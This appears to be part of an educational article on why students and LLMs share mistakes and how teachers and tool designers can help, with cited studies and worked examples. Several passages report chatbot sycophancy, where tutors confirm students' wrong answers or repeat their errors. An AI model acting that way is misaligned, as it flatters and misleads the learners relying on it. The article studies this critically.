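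Starting a new chat rarely corrects an error that the model makes consistently. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 trivia questions that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, still got wrong when asked a second time. Further requests in the same chat corrected two of them, and a new chat corrected none. The model usually gave the right answer once the user supplied it, but that doesn't help a student who doesn't know the answer. Asking again had already failed once on all of these questions, so the result doesn't show how often a new chat helps in general.

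Getting the same answer many times is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers per question from several models on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Current models are much better at such questions, but repeated answers from any one model can still result from the same mistake.

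### Whether another model helps

A second model is more likely to disagree with a wrong answer, though different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

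Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters when two models judge whether a claim is true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of the two models accepts 5% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 0.25% of false claims, and the second model would catch 95% of the first one's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between models' written answers. At that correlation, both would accept about 1.4% of false claims, and the second model would catch about 71% of the first one's mistakes. The second model is still a useful check, but it is probably less effective for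 a student whose own wrong answer already matches the first model's, because the problem may mislead both people and models.

Choosing a model from a different company may help less than choosing an accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

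Some problems may be too hard for every available model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). In related tests, every model failed on the same 7.9% of coding problems and 12.7% of science questions without answer options. The true rates may be lower, because correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. Physicists who rechecked the UGPhysics benchmark found that this had happened in most of the cases they examined.

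An answer key is usually better evidence than another LLM because someone who knows the course prepared it, though it can be wrong too. A teacher can also look at the student's reasoning and recognise a misconception that other students have had.

### When a check is worth the time

Nobody can check everything. If a student who catches an error can then correct it, a rough estimate is

value of a check = chance of an error × cost of the error × chance that the check catches it

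If a problem is worth 10 points and a check catches 70% of errors, checking a matching answer in the earlier example with ordinary problems gains 0.015 × 10 × 0.7, or about 0.1 point on average, because the answer is already right 98.5% of the time. With a dominant misconception, a matching answer is right only 35% of the time, and the same check gains about 4.6 points.

| Situation | Ordinary problem | Problem with a dominant misconception |
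|---|---|---|
| The answers match | 0.1 point | 4.6 points |
| The answers differ and the student adopts the LLM's | 0.7 point | 2.7 points |

On ordinary problems, it makes sense to spend more time checking answers that differ from the LLM's, but when there is a dominant misconception, matching answers need more attention. A student often can't tell which kind of problem they have. In the earlier mixed course, where one problem in five had a dominant misconception, a matching answer was right 89% of the time, and checking one would gain about 0.8 point on average. A student has reason to check even a matching answer if the problem has a tempting shortcut or the teacher has warned about a common mistake on that topic.

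These figures leave out false alarms. If a check wrongly rejected just over 1% of right answers, and the student gave up every answer that failed, the losses would cancel the gain from checking matching answers on ordinary problems. When a matching answer fails, the student should therefore look for a mistake in the check before changing the answer. The 70% is also only an assumption, and a check that repeats the shared mistake will not catch it.

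A student who trusts a wrong answer on homework can lose marks and also keep a misconception. The misconception can do more harm in an exam, where the same idea may appear in several questions.

### What to do with a remaining doubt

When a chatbot's reply is vague or conflicts with other sources, some students look for confirmation elsewhere. Li, Zhao and colleagues report this in *Epistemic Cognition and Uncertainty Navigation with a Domain-Specific AI Chatbot* (2026), based on interviews with 12 students after a semester-long cloud computing course with its own chatbot, Cyberbot. The students mainly used Cyberbot to check whether their approach matched what the course expected. Its replies most often made them more confident in their existing plans or led to small adjustments. They also drew on classmates, instructors and technical documentation.

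The researchers describe this as calibrated trust, but nobody compared the students' decisions with correct answers, so the interviews can't show whether they trusted the right replies. A student who doubts only vague or conflicting replies would also miss a clearly worded reply that wrongly confirms their answer.

Students cannot count on finding their mistakes by rereading their own work, either. *Identifying Differences in Diagnostic Skills between Physics Students* (2016) asked students to diagnose their mistakes on a quiz, with different kinds of help. In two groups, only 35% and 40% of those who had chosen the wrong physical principles fully diagnosed that mistake. Among those who had applied the principles incorrectly, no more than 15% fully diagnosed that mistake in any of the three groups given help or notes.

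A student who remains unsure can make a teacher's job easier by recording:

- their own answer and working from before they read the LLM's, with the time if possible
- the LLM's answer, the name of the model and the exact request, which shows whether it included the student's answer
- the first line where the two solutions differ or, if they match, any assumption that both make without justifying it
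- each check and its result
- how confident they are, and which step they doubt

If the student's wrong answer matches the LLM's, their early working is also some evidence that they did not copy it. It is best to save the working before opening the chat, because notes written afterwards are much weaker evidence.

The student should ask the teacher about a specific step, not just which answer is right. In the circuit problem, the student could ask why the reactive power should cancel at the ends of the range when moving both points inward by 6 VAr lowers the worst case from 48 to 42. If the work is due before the teacher can reply, the student can write the same observation beside the answer. In the Georgia Tech exam, that note would have identified ChatGPT's main error and refuted its claim that nobody could do better, even if the student had never found the best design.

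## What can teachers and tool designers do?

A teacher can help a student who asks about a specific step, but a student who has made the same mistake as the LLM may see nothing to ask about. Teachers and researchers have therefore used warnings, lessons, written justifications and different kinds of chatbot to try to change how students treat LLM answers in general.

A measure taken by teachers or tool designers can affect how often students notice errors, accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and how much they learn. Most studies cover only one or two of these outcomes, and improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others. No study seems to have compared students who shared the LLM's mistake with students who did not, so we mostly have to infer whether a measure would help when the student and the LLM make the same mistake.

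### Warnings and expressions of doubt

In an experiment at the University of Toronto, reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 students in an upper-year databases course a difficult question with five options, any number of which could be right. The students first answered alone and could then revise their answers with a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them for accuracy.

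After using the tutor, students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence rose by 0.94 on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminder and by 0.14 among those who did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The reminder may have limited the damage, but both groups would have scored higher by keeping their first answers. Showing students the tutor's full instructions made their confidence rise less but did not protect their scores.

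Students asked the tutor questions such as "is option c correct?", and Bo and colleagues suspect that the tutor's sycophancy made its replies misleading. If a student named a wrong option, the tutor could easily have confirmed it. A general reminder to check answers gives that student no reason to doubt one option more than another.

A warning can also lead students to seek more help from the source it warns about. When Nagashima and colleagues warned pupils in Tokyo about their mathematics tutor, the pupils requested more hints from that tutor than a comparison group did, whose message asked them only to read the tutor's guidance carefully. The warning did not detectably change pupils' error rate or time per step, and many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the effect on learning is unknown. If the tutor had shared a pupil's misconception, more hints would probably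 have reinforced it.

Designers can also change how a chatbot replies. Tiffany Li and colleagues found that learners reported few of a chatbot's errors, then tested two such changes in a 2026 quasi-experiment. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong replies, but the effects on learning were mixed.

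Shorter replies may make contradictions easier to notice because the conflicting statements are closer together. A shorter version of ChatGPT's circuit solution might have made the contradictory leftover figures more obvious, but not the mistaken choice of cancellation points.

If an LLM hedges on every reply, the hedges don't help students tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an LLM is right 95% of the time, and hedges on 60% of its wrong replies and 5% of its right ones. About 39% of the hedged replies would then be wrong, compared with 2% of the others, so students would know which replies to spend their time checking. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible.

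Selective hedging would still miss errors that the model makes consistently. A tool that estimated uncertainty from how much a model's answers varied would have assigned its highest confidence to the Duke questions where GPT-5.1 always chose the same wrong option.

Students seem to check an LLM's answer more often when it hedges. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, recorded how 19 high-school students on a summer course answered questions about current events, some too recent for the LLMs to know about. Students checked the answer elsewhere in 3 of the 16 cases where the LLM simply stated it, and in 6 of the 10 where the LLM mentioned the limits of its knowledge or recommended checking. These numbers are small, and the hedged replies may have concerned questions that students already found doubtful.

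### Lessons about LLM errors

Those 19 students were in a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on hallucinations that Grace Li and colleagues taught in June 2025. Before the lesson, all 19 agreed that LLMs can produce false information, but few could explain why. Only one showed any awareness of the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. The lesson covered this cutoff, sycophancy, and how LLMs produce plausible text by predicting one word after another. It also taught students to check answers against other sources.

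Their understanding improved a great deal. Afterwards, 16 of the 19 mentioned the knowledge cutoff, and the number who could describe how word-by-word prediction leads to false statements rose from 3 to 18.

The students' behaviour changed much more on one task than on the other. On the questions about current events, the number who accepted an LLM's answer without checking fell from nine (eight elsewhere in the paper) to one. When the students had to find ten links to support one side of a debate, the number who submitted at least one source that didn't exist fell only from seven to four. Three of those four had checked their answers to the current-events questions, so they knew how to check but did not always do it.

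Grace Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Checking ten links is tedious, whereas looking up one fact takes about as much effort as asking an LLM. The class had also gone over the answers to the first set of current-events questions, so students learned that the LLM had misled them. They got no such feedback on their links. One student wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me". The study had no comparison group, and the second set of questions was different and shorter, so it can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the feedback.

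The feedback is the more promising part for a student who shares the LLM's mistake. A student who wrongly believed that a singer had cancelled a concert, and read the same thing in an LLM's answer, would still learn the truth when the class reviewed the answers.

Teaching students to avoid sycophancy is more relevant to the problem of shared errors, but the results are discouraging. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations. They ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, which did not have the experts' ranking, and then submitted a final ranking.

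People's first choices included an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items outside the experts' top six. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in GPT-4o's own top six. The more of a person's errors GPT-4o repeated, the worse the final ranking tended to be. Some of this pattern may not come from people influencing GPT-4o, because an item that misleads people could also mislead GPT-4o on its own.

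After two of the four tasks, everyone watched a short video about LLMs and sycophancy. About half the participants then learned general prompting techniques, while the others learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. The second training did not detectably reduce the share of people's errors that GPT-4o repeated (p = 0.71). It did cut the odds that GPT-4o put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the person had, by about three quarters relative to the other group. But moving a wrong item to a different position does not correct the error, and final rankings were no more accurate.

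Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that prompting advice may not be enough and that the systems need to change. For example, a tool could have the LLM solve the problem before it receives the student's work, so the student would not have to remember to leave it out. This would not help with mistakes the LLM makes on its own.

A lesson can also change how students work with an incomplete answer. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with an LLM. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the LLM needed. When pupils used one of these incomplete prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with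 28% for the others. They also scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. The faults were also gaps in the prompts rather than complete and convincing wrong solutions. Clerc and colleagues cite an earlier study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course on AI did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

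### Evaluating and justifying

Teachers can also have students evaluate LLM answers as part of their coursework. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, did this in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University with 220 students. Each of six homework assignments had four exercises, three of which were the same for everyone. For the fourth, one group solved a problem themselves while the other had ChatGPT-4o solve it and then evaluated the solution. The groups swapped roles after the midterm exam.

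The midterm is the cleanest comparison, because by the final exam both groups had done both activities. The groups averaged 60.7 and 61.8 out of 101 on the midterm, and the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about five points. Final exam results and course grades were also very similar. Scores also differed little on an exam question designed to resemble the evaluation exercises, but the midterm version was too hard to reveal much, with a median score of zero in both groups.

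Replacing the exercise made no detectable difference to what students learned, but it was worth only 10 of the 100 points on each assignment, so this result does not show that evaluating LLM solutions is useless. A teacher who wants students to practise finding errors can probably make a swap of this size without harming exam results. Dickey and colleagues suspect that any benefit depends on making students repair the solution and reflect on it, as well as criticise it.

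Asking for reasons had a clearer effect on students' decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec's *Think Before You Accept* (2026) had students in a data science course write a short research proposal, then gave each of them eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound. The researchers had told GPT-4.1 to make the other four flawed, with an invented or misapplied theory, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of the results, and an unsuitable structure. Students decided whether to accept each suggestion, and about half, chosen at random, also had to write a reason for every decision.

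The 65 students who only made choices accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, while the 64 who also gave reasons accepted 41%. Giving reasons did not reduce acceptance of sound suggestions, which was 81% without reasons and 86% with them. All the students had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who gave no reasons still often relied on it when it was wrong.

Making students decide on each suggestion separately wasn't enough either. Of those who made eight separate choices without giving reasons, 31% accepted everything, compared with 32% of those who could accept all the suggestions with one click and 16% of those who had to give reasons.

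The students' reasons were often superficial. Some wrote only "it's reasonable" or used the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. Students who gave reasons also took longer, and asking for reasons may have hinted that something was wrong, so Tao and colleagues can't say whether the reasoning, the extra time or the hint made the difference.

Only 14 students mentioned that the invented theory might be false. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their own argument or was irrelevant to it. They were right to reject it, but they would not have had that reason if the LLM had agreed with them. A student who shares the LLM's mistake can write a sincere and detailed justification for accepting it, because the same reasoning produced their own answer. Tao and colleagues similarly worry that the exercise mostly helps students who already know enough to spot the flaw.

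A teacher might help such a student more by asking what result would show that an answer is wrong than by asking why it is right. The student would then look for that result. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with LLM answers.

### The cost of distrust

All these measures may teach students to distrust LLMs in general, and so to reject correct help. Only two of the studies above measured acceptance of both good and bad material in a way that lets the two be compared.

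| Measure | Flawed material accepted | Sound material rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI writing suggestions, no reasons required | 65% | 19% |
| AI writing suggestions, reasons required | 41% | 14% |
| Suggested prompts, no workshop | 67% | 21% |
| Suggested prompts, after the workshop | 52% | 26% |

Written reasons made students more selective. The workshop's effect is less certain. Pupils who had attended it accepted fewer poor prompts and slightly fewer good ones, but the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

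The experiment on written reasons doesn't show whether requiring them helps when an LLM is nearly always right. Half of the suggestions in that experiment were flawed, which Tao and colleagues acknowledge is far above the usual rate. If only 50 of 1,000 suggestions were flawed, requiring reasons would stop students from accepting about 12 of those 50. But if it also made them reject about 12 more of the 950 sound suggestions (1.3%), and both mistakes were equally harmful, the benefit would be gone. The experiment found no increase in rejected sound suggestions, but it was too small to rule out an increase of four or five percentage points.

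The harm from a false alarm depends on what the student does next. In the French study, pupils who had not attended the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt than when they accepted it. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop, perhaps because they had learned to write good replacements.

Teachers can also show students when to distrust an LLM. Students in the Toronto experiment wanted to know how accurate their tutor was, both overall and for each answer. Before a course starts, a teacher could give each homework problem to an LLM several times and note which ones it gets wrong. The teacher could then compare those wrong answers with the most common mistakes in previous years' work to find the problems on which the LLM is most likely to confirm a student's wrong answer. Students would learn much more from a warning on those few problems than from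 a notice under every reply.

### Giving the tool an answer key

The clearest improvement in learning came from a trial in which the AI already had the right answers. In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with 165 students in an introductory university physics course and analysed results from 141. The students took a 30-question test on forces and motion, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. A website then showed them each question they had got wrong, one at a time, and asked them to explain their reasoning.

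Students in one group discussed each of these questions with GPT-4o in three rounds of conversation. The researchers presented GPT-4o as a fallible peer and told students that it could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. Students in the control group talked to GPT-4o about the history of physics instead. Everyone then took a second test on the same concepts.

| | Discussed their mistakes | Discussed history |
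|---|---|---|
| Students | 70 | 71 |
| First test | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Second test | 73.2% | 62.7% |

Weijers and colleagues also report the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a group achieves:

gain = (second score − first score) / (100 − first score)

Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives 46% for the students who discussed their mistakes and 23% for the others. The paper's figures are 47.9% and 27.6%, but the gap between the groups is large either way.

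The trial doesn't show that calling an AI a peer helps, because no group had the same conversations with an AI presented as an expert. No group simply read the correct answers either, so we can't tell how much the conversations added. The second test followed immediately, so we also don't know whether the improvement lasted.

For students who share an LLM's mistakes, the instructions to GPT-4o matter more than the label. They included the correct option, the student's option and the student's explanation, and told GPT-4o to correct the misconception. Without this help, GPT-4o answered only 59% of the first test's questions correctly, so on many of them it might otherwise have agreed with a student's wrong answer. Students had also already seen on the website that their answer was wrong.

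Physics graduate students graded all 822 conversations and found that GPT-4o made at least one definitely false statement in nearly 20% of them and explained the main concept inaccurately in 11%. Yet students did about equally well on the matching question in the second test regardless of how good the explanation had been. Weijers and colleagues suggest that thinking and talking about the concept mattered more than the explanation. Alternatively, even a poor explanation may have pointed students to the right option, and they may have worked out part of the reason themselves.

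Many tutoring tools withhold answers and give hints to protect learning. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than those who practised with a textbook and notes. Students with a version that gave hints avoided this loss but learned no more than the textbook group.

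Limiting a tutor to hints doesn't prevent false confirmations. The Toronto tutor's instructions forbade it to give direct solutions, but it still misled students. *Turning Errors into Successes* explores tutoring that steps in only after a mistake. Such a tutor first has to recognise the mistake, and if it checks the student's work against its own faulty solution, it will stay silent when the student needs help.

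A designer can avoid this by having the tool compare the student's answer with a key that the teacher has checked, and using the LLM only to help explain the difference. For programming, tests can replace the key, as long as the teacher writes them from the problem statement and not from the LLM's program. Checking only the final answer can't detect faulty reasoning that happens to give the right number, so a teacher still needs to read some of the work.

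### Adding a test to an error-finding task

In an error-finding task like the Georgia Tech exam, a student whose own answer matches the LLM's knows there is an error but may not know where it is. The Purdue exercises ask students to name the first incorrect step, explain what fails, repair it and describe the misconception behind it. This structure suits students who can see the error, but those who can't will get stuck on the first instruction.

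The teacher can help that student make progress by supplying a fact that the wrong solution does not match. In the circuit problem, the teacher would only need to say, "There is a design whose power factor never falls below 0.85." ChatGPT's design falls to 0.72, so a student with the same design would know that its component values, and not just the commentary, needed to change. The student could also test other values against the 0.85 target.

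A simpler case with a known answer can show where the mistake is. Suppose the load's reactive demand runs from 0 to 40 VAr and the designer may use only one permanently connected capacitor. A 40 VAr capacitor cancels the largest demand but leaves a surplus of 40 VAr when the demand is zero. A 20 VAr capacitor is never off by more than 20 VAr. A student who works this out learns that the capacitor should match the middle of the range, and can then treat each switch setting in the exam problem as the same task on half of the range.

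A test case has to be one that the faulty method gets wrong. One of the Purdue examples is about building a roller coaster from pieces of track, each a string of steps up (+) and down (−). The aim is to build the longest ride that never goes below ground and ends at ground level. The AI's solution tracked only each piece's overall change in height, so it would accept a ride made of the single piece "−+", which ends at ground level but starts by going underground. A student who had also considered only the overall change would see the mistake as soon as they drew this piece. The piece "+−" would not reveal the mistake, because the faulty method handles it correctly.

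In another example, the task is to convert one problem into another. The first problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target, and the second is to decide whether some of them multiply to a target. The AI's solution replaces every number a, including the target, with 2 to the power a. This works with small numbers, so 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. But the conversion must also be quick, and the new numbers can be far too long to write down efficiently. If a is 1,000,000, which has seven digits, the new number has more than 300,000 digits.

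| Wrong idea | A check it passes | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel reactive power at the ends of the range | The leftover is zero at −36 and 60 VAr | A design exists with a power factor of at least 0.85 |
| Track only each piece's overall change in height | The piece "+−" | The piece "−+" |
| Replace a with 2 to the power a | Small numbers such as 2, 3 and 5 | The number of digits when a is one million |

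Tools can also include such tests. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tool that deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for students to review. A designer who plants a mistake can store an input that exposes it and offer that input to students who get stuck.

If students receive the test with the task, though, they do less of the error-finding themselves. A teacher can avoid this by collecting answers in stages. Students first submit their own solution, then read the LLM's and submit a judgement of it, and only then receive the test. Their own solutions show which students made the LLM's mistake independently, and the test gives those students a way to find it before the teacher explains it.

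It also helps to include some correct LLM solutions without saying which they are, so that students can't succeed by rejecting everything.
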